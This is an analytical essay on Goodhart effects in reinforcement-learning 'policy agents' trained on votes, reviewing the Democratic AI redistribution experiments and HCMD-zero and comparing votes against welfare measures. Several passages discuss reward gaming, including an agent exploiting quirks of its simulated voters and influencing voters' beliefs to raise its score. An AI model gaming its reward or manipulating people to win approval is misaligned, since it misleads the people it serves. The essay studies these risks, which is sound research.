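# Goodhart effects when a policy agent is trained to win majority approval

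## What is a vote-trained policy agent, and what would count as its going wrong?

In economics, a mechanism is a rule that determines what each person receives based on what everyone does. A tax schedule is a mechanism, and so is the rule that turns auction bids into a winner and a price. Economists have traditionally designed mechanisms with equations, which become unmanageable in even slightly complicated settings. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) reviews a newer approach, in which researchers use reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a numerical reward) to train a neural network that sets the rule. A policy agent is a network trained this way to set the rule by which a group shares out its resources.

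A policy agent is vote-trained if its reward consists of people's votes between its mechanism and a rival one, or of predictions of those votes. *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) describes such an agent. People played an investment game under both mechanisms and then voted for the one they wanted to play again. The rival mechanism is the baseline, and the agent has majority approval when more than half of those voting prefer its mechanism to the baseline. By contrast, in the AI Economist, a well-known simulation, researchers rewarded a tax-setting agent for the product of total income and equality of income.

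In a toy case, five people live under a baseline that gives each of them 20 coins. A policy agent offers a different mechanism, which may change how the coins are divided and how many there are in total. Each person votes for the offer or the baseline, and three votes win.

### Why reward votes at all

People disagree about what a fair distribution is, and a researcher who writes a definition of fairness into the reward will probably write in their own. Koster and colleagues' main argument for votes is that they avoid this problem by letting the people who live under the mechanism judge it, so researchers don't have to decide in advance how much output to give up for equality. The AI Economist shows what can happen when researchers write the definition themselves. Its first version set marginal tax rates above 50% at every income level and as high as 80% on lower incomes, which Tacchetti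 and colleagues think voters would be unlikely to accept. They present this as an example of how simulated people differ from real ones, but the reward also included no penalty for unpopular taxes.

Electoral theory gives some independent support for treating votes as a guide to total utility. *A theory of voting in large elections* models voters who choose with some randomness. If there are enough voters and their utilities meet a technical condition, candidates who seek the largest expected margin all end up offering the policy with the highest expected sum of utilities. Pivato (2014), in *Condorcet Meets Bentham*, reaches a similar result for an option that beats every other in pairwise votes, provided that utilities follow a suitable distribution. *Majority Rule and Utilitarian Welfare* shows that when voting carries a cost, a large electorate almost certainly picks the option with the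 higher total utility, presumably because people with little at stake stay at home.

So votes are not an arbitrary stand-in for welfare, but these theorems rely on large electorates, and several also rely on candidates who respond to each other's offers. Neither condition holds for an agent that trains against a fixed baseline with groups of four or five people who all vote. The models also differ in the kind of welfare they maximise. In Banks and Duggan's *Probabilistic Voting in the Spatial Model of Elections*, the equilibria maximise a weighted sum of utilities, in which some people can count for more than others. In *Electoral outcomes with probabilistic voting and Nash social welfare maxima*, competition for votes maximises a Nash-type function, which multiplies people's gains rather than adding them as a utilitarian would.

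Researchers who use votes also keep more discretion than the argument suggests. They still choose the baseline and, as Tacchetti and colleagues stress, whom to sample and how to combine the votes. Koster and colleagues warn that the method could favour a majority over a minority, and they offer it as a way to find candidate policies, leaving people to decide whether to adopt one.

### Votes, victories and welfare

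"Trained to win votes" can mean trained to maximise either the expected number of votes or the chance of winning. If $p_i$ is the probability that person $i$ votes for the agent's mechanism, the expected number of votes is the sum of the $p_i$. The chance of winning is the probability that at least three of the five people vote for the mechanism.

Suppose one offer gives each of the five people a 55% chance of voting for it. It gets 2.75 votes on average and wins about 59% of the time. A second offer gives three people a 90% chance and the other two no chance. It gets 2.7 votes on average but wins about 73% of the time. An agent rewarded for each vote prefers the first offer, while an agent rewarded for winning prefers the second.

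Patty (2004), in *Generic Difference of Expected Vote Share and Probability of Victory Maximization*, proved that this kind of divergence is the normal case. With three or more voters who vote probabilistically, a policy that meets the mathematical conditions for maximising expected votes almost never meets those for maximising the chance of victory. The reason is visible in the derivatives. If a small change in the offer shifts each person's probability by $\Delta p_i$, then

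$$\Delta(\text{expected votes}) = \sum_i \Delta p_i, \qquad \Delta(\text{chance of winning}) \approx \sum_i \delta_i \, \Delta p_i,$$

where $\delta_i$ is the probability that person $i$'s vote decides the outcome. In the second offer above, each of the three favoured voters is decisive 81% of the time (whenever the other two both vote yes), and each of the excluded voters only about 24% of the time. An agent that maximises victories therefore gains over three times as much from firming up a supporter as from an equal shift in someone it has already lost. When every voter is equally likely to be decisive the weights drop out and the two objectives pull the same way; Patty (2001), in *Plurality and Probability of Victory*, had earlier worked out conditions under which they agree.

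Koster and colleagues say they aimed for a mechanism that a majority of people prefer, but they trained the agent to maximize the number of votes, summed over the four players and averaged over simulated games. Likewise, in the games with human players, a mechanism's chance of governing the final bonus round equalled its share of the four votes, so a fourth vote raised that chance as much as a third. If the agent were rewarded only for winning, votes beyond the number needed to win would earn nothing, and it would have less incentive to satisfy a minority.

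Neither objective includes welfare. Each person casts one vote, whether they stand to gain one coin, gain thirty, or lose everything.

### Three measures of welfare

Welfare means how well off people are under a mechanism. Three measures of it are enough for most purposes: total earnings, the earnings of the worst-off person, and a sum of utilities with diminishing returns, in which each extra coin adds less the more coins a person already has. A simple version of the third measure adds up the square roots of each person's coins, so a person's fifth coin adds about 0.24 and their twenty-sixth adds about 0.10.

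The measures can disagree even among five people:

| Mechanism | Total earnings | Worst off | Sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: 20 coins each | 100 | 20 | 22.4 |
| Four people get 30, one gets 19 | 139 | 19 | 26.3 |
| One person gets 60, four get 12 | 108 | 12 | 21.6 |

The second row is much better on two measures and slightly worse on the third. In the last row, only the total goes up.

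Philosophers have disagreed about this choice for decades. John Rawls asked what rules people would pick from behind a "veil of ignorance", not knowing their place in society, and answered that they would protect the worst off. The economist John Harsanyi used the same thought experiment but concluded that people would pick rules that raise average wellbeing, as *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) recounts. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) argues that people behind the veil would lean towards principles that favour equality or give priority to the worse off or, in a strong version, provide the greatest benefit to the least well off. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) objects to maximising the minimum because an agent that did so would help only the least contented person, whereas even the most progressive societies also help everyone else.

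The sum with diminishing returns is a compromise, and someone also has to choose how fast the returns diminish. So a claim that an agent won votes by sacrificing welfare must name the welfare measure it uses. For example, a strict Rawlsian would consider the second mechanism in the table a failure, while nearly everyone else would consider it a great success.

### Goodhart's law

In this setting, votes are a proxy, meaning a measurable quantity that someone optimises in place of the thing they want. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) starts from the popular wording, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines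 the effect more exactly: a Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. The paper distinguishes four ways this can happen.

Regressional Goodhart requires only noise. If the proxy equals the goal plus random error, selecting for a high proxy also selects for a large error. If researchers try a hundred mechanisms on small groups and keep the one with the most votes, its vote count will reflect both real merit and a lucky draw of voters. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest variant to beat, since an analyst can discount a high score for its likely error. The discount corrects the estimate but does not remove the underlying error.

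Extremal Goodhart occurs when an agent optimizes a proxy beyond the range of cases in which it tracked the goal. Among the mechanisms people have lived under so far, the popular ones may also have left nobody destitute, but an agent searching hard for votes can find popular mechanisms that leave some people destitute. This is harder to anticipate than noise, because the existing data may fit the old relationship well.

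In the causal variant, the optimiser changes something that correlated with the goal but did not cause it. If careful designers have tended both to pay people well and to explain their rules simply, an agent may win votes by simplifying its explanation without paying anyone more. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes the same pattern in chatbots. If longer answers are better only because they tend to be more informative, training a chatbot to score well on a network that predicts human ratings can make its answers longer but no better.

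Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with goals of its own. Tacchetti and colleagues note that participants who know their votes will train the agent may vote to skew the eventual mechanism in their favour. The agent being trained can also be the second party, if it influences voters' beliefs to raise its score.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which optimising the proxy further doesn't help the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. They prove that which form occurs depends on the tails of the distribution of the discrepancy between proxy and goal. If huge discrepancies are not too rare, hard optimisation tends to find them.

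A vote-trained agent goes wrong when its votes keep rising with training while welfare, on a stated measure, stalls or falls. This can be true even of a mechanism that beats the baseline on both votes and earnings, if an earlier version of the agent won fewer votes but left people better off. If an agent never learned to win votes and produces a bad mechanism, that is a failure but not a Goodhart effect.

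### From payoff to reward

Between what a mechanism does to people and the number that trains the agent lie several steps:

true payoff → perceived payoff → vote → predicted vote → reward

The perceived payoff can differ from the true one whenever a downside is hidden, delayed or hard to work out. People see what they received but not what they would have received under a rule they never tried.

Votes mostly don't record the size of a voter's perceived gain or loss, because each ballot counts once. Voters also consider more than their own payoff. When Koster and colleagues questioned their players after the vote, the belief that a mechanism would leave the player individually better off was by far the best predictor of the vote, but beliefs about fairness and about everyone doing better also predicted it.

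Training uses predicted votes because it takes far more votes than researchers can collect from people. Koster and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate how people played, and used a formula to predict how these virtual players would vote. The probability of choosing a mechanism rises, along an S-shaped curve, with the payout it gives the player relative to the player's starting coins. Payout leaves out the coins a player chose to keep, so the formula does not track total earnings exactly. The virtual players also cannot be mistaken about what they were paid. The formula's predictions were inaccurate in some real elections. Against the toughest baseline, the agent's mechanism was predicted to win 51.3% of votes in the most unequal groups but won 43.5%. In equal groups, it was predicted to win 51.9% and won 64.5%.

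The last step turns predicted votes into a reward. Researchers choose whether to reward votes or victories, which voters to count, and which baseline to compare against. The choice of baseline can change the result. In the five-person case, an offer of 10 coins each loses all five votes against the baseline of 20 coins each, but would win all five against a baseline of 5 coins each.

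## What did the vote-trained redistribution agent learn, and did the players gain?

In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on simulated votes to design a mechanism that real people would vote for. When real people voted, the agent's mechanism beat three well-known rules for dividing money and also beat human referees who were trying to win votes.

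There is less evidence about welfare. The agent's mechanism probably left poorer players better off than two of the three rules did. Compared with the third rule, which was the hardest to beat, there is little sign in the votes that poorer players gained, and about two-thirds of the agent's winning margin came from groups in which everyone started with the same amount.

### The game

Four people play together online for real money. At the start of each round, the head player receives 10 coins and the three tail players all receive the same amount, either 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 coins each. A group in which the tail players get 4 coins each is written (10, 4, 4, 4). The head player is chosen at random, and endowments stay the same throughout.

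Each player privately chooses how many coins to put into a common fund and keeps the rest. The fund grows by a factor of 1.6, and the mechanism then divides all of it among the four players. If player $i$ has endowment $e_i$, contributes $c_i$ and receives a payout of $y_i$ from the fund, their return for the round is

$$y_i + e_i - c_i.$$

Each coin a player contributes becomes 1.6 coins. If the mechanism splits the fund equally, 0.4 comes back to that player and 0.4 goes to each of the others. The group gains 0.6 of a coin, but the contributor loses 0.6. Everyone would do well if everyone contributed, but each player does better by holding back.

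Groups first played ten practice rounds with an equal split. They then played ten rounds under each of two "referees", A and B. One was the agent's mechanism and the other was a rival, and the researchers balanced the order across groups. Nobody told the players what rule either referee followed, so they had to learn it from the results screen, which showed every player's contribution and earnings after each round. They then voted and played four more rounds under one of the two referees.

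### Three ways to divide the fund

The rivals were three rules that correspond loosely to positions in political philosophy. Write $C$ for the group's total contribution, $\rho_i = c_i/e_i$ for the fraction of their endowment that player $i$ contributes, and $P$ for the sum of those fractions over the four players. The payouts are then:

$$\text{strict egalitarian: } y_i = \frac{1.6\,C}{4} \qquad \text{libertarian: } y_i = 1.6\,c_i \qquad \text{liberal egalitarian: } y_i = 1.6\,C\,\frac{\rho_i}{P}$$

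Under the strict egalitarian rule, payouts don't depend on who contributed. The libertarian rule returns each player's own contribution with interest, which removes the dilemma but preserves the initial inequality. The liberal egalitarian rule bases payouts on the fraction of their coins each player contributes, so a player who gives 2 coins out of 4 gets as much as one who gives 5 out of 10.

The formulas give the following results for one round in a (10, 4, 4, 4) group. Surplus is the group's total return divided by its total endowment, and the Gini coefficient measures inequality of returns from 0 (all equal) towards 1.

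| Rule and behaviour | Head player's return | Each tail player's return | Surplus | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any rule, nobody contributes | 10 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Strict egalitarian, only tail players contribute | 14.8 | 4.8 | 1.33 | 0.26 |
| Libertarian, everyone contributes everything | 16 | 6.4 | 1.60 | 0.20 |
| Liberal egalitarian, everyone contributes everything | 8.8 | 8.8 | 1.60 | 0 |
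| Liberal egalitarian, only tail players contribute | 10 | 6.4 | 1.33 | 0.09 |

The last two rows show the main difficulty in designing a mechanism here. If everyone contributes everything, the liberal egalitarian rule is as productive as the libertarian one and pays every player 8.8 coins. But the head player could get 10 by keeping everything, and the tail players would then earn 6.4 each, the same as under the libertarian rule. Redistribution helps the tail players only while the head player continues to contribute.

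If each tail player has $t$ coins and everyone contributes everything, the head player gets back $1.6(10+3t)/4$, which exceeds the 10 coins they started with only when $t$ is greater than 5. So the head player has a reason to withhold coins in the two most unequal conditions and much less reason in the others.

People behaved roughly as this arithmetic suggests. In a first experiment with 756 players, Koster and colleagues measured contributions under the three rules. Contributions fell over the ten rounds under strict egalitarian, as they usually do in this kind of game, and rose under libertarian. Under liberal egalitarian, tail players with 2 or 4 coins quickly learned to contribute, but the head players in their groups didn't increase their contributions, and head players gave less when the tail players were poorer.

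### How the agent learned

The researchers used a simulated tournament to choose a baseline for the agent to train against. They blended the three rules in different proportions and had virtual players vote on every pair. The liberal egalitarian rule won, with 53% of the votes against libertarian and about 65% against rules that ignored a player's own contribution, so the agent trained against it alone.

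The virtual players were recurrent neural networks, which can use the history of a game to predict the next move. Each network took in all four players' endowments, contributions and payouts, and predicted how many coins one player would contribute next. According to the preprint by Koster and colleagues, the training data came from 4,809 ten-round games in pilot experiments. All four players stayed to the end in only 2,491 of those games. Bots replaced the players who left, and the researchers excluded the bots' moves from the data.

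The agent is a graph network, which treats the players as connected points and applies the same calculation to each of them. It distinguishes players only by their endowments and contributions, so it cannot learn to favour "player 3". Its input covers only the current round, and it has no memory of earlier ones. It outputs four shares that add up to one, so any money it withholds from one player goes to the others.

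After each pair of simulated games, the virtual players voted. The probability that player $i$ chose mechanism A over mechanism B was

$$p_i(A) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-1.4\,(R_i^A - R_i^B)}}, \qquad R_i^M = \sum_{t=1}^{10} \frac{y_{i,t}^M}{e_i},$$

where $y_{i,t}^M$ is the player's payout in round $t$ under mechanism $M$. The number 1.4 sets how steeply the probability responds, and the researchers got similar mechanisms with a wide range of other values. The agent trained to raise the sum of these probabilities over 10,000 updates, each with 2,048 simulated votes, or about 20 million votes in all.

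Dividing by the endowment makes a tail player's vote much easier to win than the head player's. If a player in a (10, 2, 2, 2) group is indifferent between the two mechanisms, adding one coin to that player's payout over the whole game raises the probability of a favourable vote from 50% to about 67% for a tail player and about 53% for the head player. By this formula, an agent that moves a coin from the head player to a tail player gains roughly five times as much support as it loses. The virtual head players' behaviour works against such transfers, because they copy real head players, who contribute less when the payout is poor.

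The formula came from pilot data in which payout relative to endowment was the best predictor of votes. The later experiments only partly support it. In regressions on the real votes, relative payout was the only variable associated with votes in the contests against every rival. But in the contest against liberal egalitarian, which the agent had trained for, absolute payout had the stronger statistical association with votes.

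### What the agent learned

Training produced the Human Centred Redistribution Mechanism (HCRM). It follows the liberal egalitarian idea of paying players according to the fraction of their endowment they contribute, except that a player who contributes less than about half gets almost nothing back.

For a head player with 10 coins, this makes a small contribution the worst choice. Someone who puts in 4 coins and gets nothing back ends the round with 6, while someone who puts in nothing keeps all 10. Koster and colleagues interpret the sanction as the agent discovering that people in social dilemmas like to see free riders punished, which fits earlier experiments on punishment. The sanction may also, or instead, win votes because it leads people to contribute more, which leaves more to share.

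The second explanation probably matters most in equal groups. When everyone has 10 coins, the libertarian and liberal egalitarian formulas are identical, and both already make it worthwhile to contribute everything. No mechanism can raise the group's total above what full contribution produces, but it can get players to contribute fully sooner. Tacchetti and colleagues suggest that the agent did this by overcompensating generous players, so that participants who didn't know the rule learned faster that contributing pays.

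### The elections

Players who had taken no part in training then voted between HCRM and one of the three rules. HCRM won 66.2% of the votes against strict egalitarian (513 of 776), 60.8% against libertarian (450 of 740) and 54.5% against liberal egalitarian (951 of 1,744). All three results were statistically significant after Koster and colleagues corrected for group members sharing the same experience.

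Head and tail players often voted in opposite directions, which these totals don't show. The table gives the share of each group that voted for HCRM, calculated from the published counts.

| Endowments | Against strict egalitarian: tail / head | Against libertarian: tail / head | Against liberal egalitarian: tail / head |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 2, 2, 2) | 67% / 27% | 81% / 20% | 41% / 61% |
| (10, 4, 4, 4) | 81% / 40% | 85% / 11% | 49% / 60% |
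| (10, 6, 6, 6) | 70% / 41% | 72% / 30% | 57% / 63% |
| (10, 8, 8, 8) | 68% / 72% | 70% / 26% | 56% / 40% |
| (10, 10, 10, 10) | 71% / 71% | 60% / 66% | 65% / 62% |

The percentages for head players are rough because each is based on 32 to 43 people in the first two contests and 82 to 93 in the third. In the bottom row, "head" is only a label.

The vote between HCRM and the libertarian rule looks like ordinary class voting. In the unequal groups, 77% of tail players chose HCRM and 78% of head players chose the libertarian rule, which let them keep their advantage. HCRM won because there were three tail players for every head player.

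When players chose between HCRM and liberal egalitarian, about 60% of head players in the three most unequal conditions preferred HCRM. Tail players in the (10, 2, 2, 2) groups preferred liberal egalitarian, and across all the unequal groups, tail players split almost evenly, with 50.4% for HCRM. An agent that had learned to buy the votes of the poor with the money of the rich should have produced the reverse pattern. It seems that HCRM treated head players somewhat better than liberal egalitarian did where inequality was greatest, perhaps because keeping them in the game was worth more than another transfer.

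HCRM's overall win over liberal egalitarian, with 54.5% of the votes, is less impressive when the same counts are split by condition. HCRM won 64.5% of the votes in equal groups but 51.8% (711 of 1,372) in the four unequal conditions combined, which is too close to an even split to rule out chance. Koster and colleagues did find a significant lead in the two moderately unequal conditions, where HCRM also won 54.5%. They found no reliable difference in the two most unequal conditions and concluded that liberal egalitarian was an equally good alternative there.

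Some of the published numbers are inconsistent, though not in ways that change who won overall. The article's text gives HCRM 47.4% against liberal egalitarian under the most unequal "conditions", while the preprint's supplementary table gives 43.5% for (10, 2, 2, 2). The 47.4% pools (10, 2, 2, 2) with (10, 4, 4, 4), as adding up the votes in the preprint's table shows. For (10, 2, 2, 2) alone, the preprint divides HCRM's 162 votes by 372, while the article's chart divides them by 352, which gives 46.0%. The 46.0% is the better figure because the article's counts add up to its stated total of 1,744 and the preprint's do not. For the libertarian contest, the article's text uses 740 votes, but the counts in its chart add up to 716, which would put HCRM at 62.8%. The article also gives 2,508 participants for these three contests, fewer than the 3,260 votes it reports.

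### Human referees

Beating three simple formulas may only show that the formulas are crude, so Koster and colleagues also compared the agent, HCRM, with people. They recruited 61 former players as referees, gave them up to an hour of training, and offered them £2 for every vote they won. The referees took a quiz on the rules and practised on virtual players for three full games and one shorter one, learning after each full game how many votes they had received. Each referee then divided the fund for a real group with endowments of (10, 4, 4, 4), and the group compared the referee with HCRM.

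HCRM won 138 of 219 votes, or 63%. (The article's text says 62.4% and the preprint's says 63.3%.) Some players dropped out, but HCRM's share was almost the same, 62.2%, in the 43 games that everyone finished. The researchers delayed the announcement of HCRM's decisions so that it would not win merely by being quick, and it was slower on average than the human referees, at 40 seconds a round against 33.

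Tail players favoured HCRM by 113 votes to 50, while head players leaned towards the human referee, by 31 to 25. This fits the referees' payouts, which generally responded less to contributions than HCRM's did. The referees were more reluctant than HCRM to leave the head player with very little, and they rewarded tail players too little for contributing generously out of the little they had.

It is unclear how much we can conclude from this about human judgement. The referees had an hour of practice and the agent had millions of simulated games, though Koster and colleagues point out that the referees also had a lifetime of dealing with fairness. Unlike the agent, the referees could also remember what each player had done in earlier rounds. A professional economist with a week to prepare might have done much better. The players also didn't know which referee was human, and some might have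 preferred the human if they had known.

### Did the players gain?

Because every mechanism in this game hands out the whole fund, total earnings depend only on how much people contribute. If $E$ is the group's total endowment, then

$$\text{surplus} = \frac{1.6\,C + E - C}{E} = 1 + 0.6\,\frac{C}{E}.$$

Surplus runs from 1, when nobody contributes, to 1.6, when everyone contributes everything. It depends heavily on the head player, who holds 10 of the 16 coins in a (10, 2, 2, 2) group. If that player contributes nothing, surplus cannot rise above about 1.23.

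Koster and colleagues plot each game as a point by its surplus and Gini coefficient, and say that HCRM achieved "a favourable trade-off" between the two. That leaves open whether another mechanism produced a larger surplus or a more equal result. The libertarian rule, for example, gives every player a strong reason to contribute, which could raise the surplus. In the main text, they report only one direct test of surplus, in which HCRM clearly outperformed a mechanism they had trained on simulated rational players.

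The votes give indirect evidence of whether the worst off, the tail players in unequal groups, gained. Most of them preferred HCRM to strict egalitarian and libertarian, and since people voted mainly according to their own payouts, these players had probably earned more under HCRM. They split evenly between HCRM and liberal egalitarian, which gives no sign that they earned more under HCRM, and in the most unequal groups their votes slightly favored liberal egalitarian. Someone who measures welfare by the position of the worst off would have little reason to choose HCRM over liberal egalitarian, the philosopher's rule that it was built to beat.

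How much the head player lost under HCRM depends on which policy it is compared with. HCRM is broadly liberal egalitarian, so the table of returns above gives a rough idea of the loss relative to libertarian. In a (10, 4, 4, 4) group where everyone contributes everything, a head player would earn 16 coins a round under libertarian and 8.8 under liberal egalitarian. This difference helps explain why only 4 of 36 head players in those groups chose HCRM over libertarian. Compared with liberal egalitarian, head players in the same groups seem to have lost nothing, and most of them voted for HCRM.

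The rules of the game also limit how much a player can lose. A mechanism can only divide what people have put into the fund, so a player who contributes nothing always keeps their full endowment. The agent therefore could not take everything from a minority, as a tax authority in principle could. The experiment doesn't show what a vote-trained agent would do without this limit.

After voting, players answered seven questions about the two referees, including which one would lead to everyone doing better. Koster and colleagues found that every answer except the one about leniency predicted the vote. The answers are some evidence of which referee was better for the players, who had watched everyone's earnings for twenty rounds. But the earnings themselves are stronger evidence, because people who have just voted for a referee have a motive to think well of it.

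The regressions on votes are more worrying. They included the group's total contributions as a predictor alongside the player's own payout, and total contributions had no significant effect against any of the four rivals, including the mechanism trained on rational players. Since total contributions determine total earnings in this game, players who got the same payout were no more likely to vote for a mechanism because it had made the group richer. Votes tracked total earnings only to the extent that a bigger fund also raised the voter's own payout. It usually does in this game, because the head player's contributions are worth so much to everyone else, but a different game could easily have a bigger fund without bigger payouts for most voters.

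### How well did virtual players stand in for people?

The agent's training included no real elections, so its success depended on the virtual players. The preprint's supplement gives the share of virtual players' votes that went to HCRM in each condition. The table compares these predictions with the real results, which use the journal's counts.

| Endowments | Strict egalitarian: predicted / actual | Libertarian: predicted / actual | Liberal egalitarian: predicted / actual |
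|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 2, 2, 2) | 60.5% / 56.8% | 60.6% / 65.7% | 51.3% / 46.0% |
| (10, 4, 4, 4) | 61.7% / 70.3% | 54.6% / 66.7% | 51.0% / 51.8% |
| (10, 6, 6, 6) | 64.4% / 62.8% | 53.0% / 61.5% | 51.6% / 58.2% |
| (10, 8, 8, 8) | 64.2% / 68.8% | 52.3% / 59.0% | 51.5% / 51.7% |
| (10, 10, 10, 10) | 67.5% / 70.7% | 52.1% / 61.7% | 51.9% / 64.5% |

The predictions missed by about six percentage points on average. Some of that is sampling error, since a cell with 150 voters can easily be off by four points or more. But the misses were mostly in the same direction, with HCRM doing better with people than with virtual players in 12 of the 15 cells.

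The agent's mechanism largely held up when real people voted. Goodhart's law would lead one to expect an agent trained on 20 million simulated votes to exploit quirks of the simulation and then disappoint real voters. This agent likely had little room to do so because it had no memory, received only twelve numbers in each round, and used a small network.

People seem to have liked something about HCRM that the virtual players didn't capture, most clearly in equal groups. Libertarian and liberal egalitarian are the same rule there, so the bottom row tests the same matchup twice. HCRM got 52% of the virtual players' votes both times, but 62% and 64% of people's votes. The voting formula depends only on the player's own payout, so it leaves out any satisfaction people take in seeing a free rider go unpaid. Real people may also have learned from HCRM's incentives faster than the virtual players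 did.

The most important exception is the top right cell, where HCRM narrowly lost to the rule that the agent was trained to beat. With 352 votes, the five-point gap could be partly luck. If the gap is real, it is a small Goodhart effect on the votes themselves, meaning that predicted votes differed from actual ones.

### Training an agent against itself

Researchers can only build the virtual players from behaviour they have already observed, which is a deeper problem than a few points of error. To learn a good new mechanism, the agent needs an accurate model of how people will behave under it, but there are no data on that behaviour until people have played under the mechanism. Tacchetti and colleagues call this a general paradox for human-centred mechanism design. In the Democratic AI study, the pilot games covered many mechanisms, including early versions of HCRM, but the final training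 still required virtual players to respond to payouts outside the data.

Neither of the two standard ways to model people solves this. A network that imitates past behaviour can go badly wrong in new circumstances, particularly if the whole group would settle into a different pattern. For example, few people wanted a telephone until enough others had one. Researchers can instead infer what people want and assume they will pursue it, but past behaviour often fits several different sets of wants.

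In *HCMD-zero*, Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022) tried to get around the paradox by alternating between people and simulation. Groups of four people first played two games under the same random mechanism. The games differed only in how people happened to play, but people still preferred one to the other, and their votes showed what kind of outcome they liked. The researchers trained new virtual players on this data, improved the mechanism by having it compete against a copy of itself for virtual votes, and then recruited new people to play under the improved version. They repeated the cycle seven times with 1,656 participants, at a cost of about $40,000.

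Unlike the earlier study, the method doesn't require researchers to choose a baseline for the agent to beat during training or to fix a voting formula. The virtual voters learn from the endowments, contributions and payouts of all four players in all ten rounds, so their votes can in principle depend on what other players receive.

The paradox appeared in the data. Each generation of virtual players predicted later groups less accurately than earlier groups, because people changed their behaviour as the mechanism changed. When predicting contributions in the fourth cycle, virtual players trained on only the first two cycles had a normalised error of 23.3%, compared with 13.8% for those also trained on the third. The researchers had to decide how far to let the mechanism change before collecting new data. Large changes require the virtual players to extrapolate beyond the behaviour they learned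 from, while small changes require more cycles and participants.

Over the seven cycles, the mechanism came to resemble HCRM and became harsher. In groups with endowments of (10, 8, 8, 8), a head player who contributed nothing while the tail players contributed 2 coins each received about 17% of the fund in the fourth version and 6.1% in the seventh. Two training methods produced similar policies, which is decent evidence that HCRM's main features don't come from the choice of baseline or the voting formula. The evidence is not fully independent, because the same researchers ran both studies with the same game.

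The finished mechanism won 54.3% of votes against liberal egalitarian, almost exactly HCRM's share, but with a p-value just under 0.06 the result narrowly missed the usual standard of significance. Contributions were about the same under both mechanisms, and so was the balance between inequality and productivity, so if people did prefer the trained mechanism, it wasn't because it made the group richer or more equal. Balaguer and colleagues measured that balance by summing the logarithms of players' earnings, which gives less weight to extra earnings the more a player already has.

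Whether that is a Goodhart effect depends on what happened to welfare during training. Balaguer and colleagues show that each version of the mechanism won more simulated votes than the versions before it, with smaller gains towards the end, but they compare earnings and inequality with the rival only for the final version. If the fourth version had already produced the same earnings as the seventh, the last three cycles would have won more votes without raising earnings. If earnings rose along with votes until both levelled off, votes would have been a good proxy throughout. The contribution records from each cycle should make it possible to tell which happened, at least for total earnings.

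Training HCMD-zero also requires people to live under every unfinished version, including the random one at the start. This is harmless in a twenty-minute game but not with real taxes or benefits. Balaguer and colleagues say the method suits only settings where such exploration is safe. They suggest starting from a mechanism already trained on simulated data and ruling out harmful policies in advance.

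### Who votes, and do they vote honestly?

In both studies everybody voted and voting was free. *Participation Costs Narrow Democratic Cooperation* (2026) describes a preregistered experiment that varied the cost of voting. Groups of five played a similar game for 25 rounds and voted on how to redistribute the fund, with a vote costing 0, 1 or 3 units out of an income of 10 units a round. The experiment used no trained agent, so it doesn't replicate Democratic AI. But voting costs could matter for a vote-trained agent outside the laboratory. A fixed cost weighs more on someone with 2 coins than on someone with 10, and if the poorest stop voting, an agent trained on the remaining votes isn't rewarded for pleasing them.

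Dishonest votes are a separate risk. Koster and colleagues removed the incentive for them within the game by making a referee's chance of running the bonus rounds equal to its share of the votes, so nobody could gain by voting for the referee they liked less.

That safeguard doesn't stop people from voting to skew the next version of the agent, and Balaguer and colleagues list strategic voting among the limits of their method. Contributions are open to the same manipulation as votes, because the virtual players copy both. Suppose wealthy participants agree to contribute nothing whenever their payout falls below 12 coins, although they would settle for 10. A network that imitates them cannot distinguish the bluff from a sincere preference, so the agent will learn to pay head players at least 12 coins to sustain the fund.

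Players who bluff this way lose money at first, since they give up payouts they would have liked. In the Democratic AI study, they would also have gained almost nothing later, because the researchers used exclusion lists to stop people from taking part twice. A real policy agent would govern the same people year after year, so they would lose money once and could benefit for as long as the policy lasted. A small group with much to gain, such as the largest contributors, would find it easiest to coordinate a bluff.

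## When does a vote-trained agent gain by making a minority pay?

In the unequal groups of the Democratic AI game, three tail players could always outvote the head player. Even so, where inequality was greatest, most head players preferred the trained mechanism to liberal egalitarian. The reward counted votes and did not require the agent to treat head players well. An agent can sometimes win votes by taking a lot from a few people and giving a little to many. Whether the agent gains by this depends mostly on how sharply voters respond to gains and losses, and on whether the losers can make everyone else poorer by withdrawing.

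### Three votes out of five

In the earlier example, five people receive 20 coins each under the baseline. If each votes for whichever mechanism pays them more, an offer of 21, 21, 21, 0 and 0 coins wins by three votes to two. Three people gain one coin each, the other two lose all 20 of theirs, and the group loses 37 of its 100 coins. The calculations here are illustrations, not experimental results.

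If each winning offer becomes the next baseline, a few more elections can destroy nearly everything:

| Payments to the five people | Total | Vote against the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 100 | |
| 21, 21, 21, 0, 0 | 63 | wins 3–2 |
| 22, 0, 0, 1, 1 | 24 | wins 3–2 |
| 0, 1, 1, 2, 0 | 4 | wins 3–2 |
| 95, 2, 2, 0, 1 | 100 | wins 4–1 |

After three elections, 4 coins remain and all five people are poorer than when they started. This is possible because the winning coalition keeps changing. Someone who lost everything in one election will vote for a single coin in the next, so each round of losses reduces the number of coins needed to win later votes. In the last row, that number is so low that a mechanism that gives one person 95 coins wins by four votes to one.

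At 4 coins, all five people would vote to return to 20 each. The first four rows therefore form a majority cycle, in which each mechanism loses to another and the chain leads back to where it began. The political scientist Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that a chain of majority votes can lead from any policy to any other when voters judge policies on two or more dimensions and prefer those closer to their own ideal. The exception is when some policy loses to no rival, which requires a rare symmetry in the voters' ideals. Dividing money is a slightly different problem, because people here care only about their own payment, but it is unstable in the same way. Whatever the division, some three of the five people could gain by taking from the other two.

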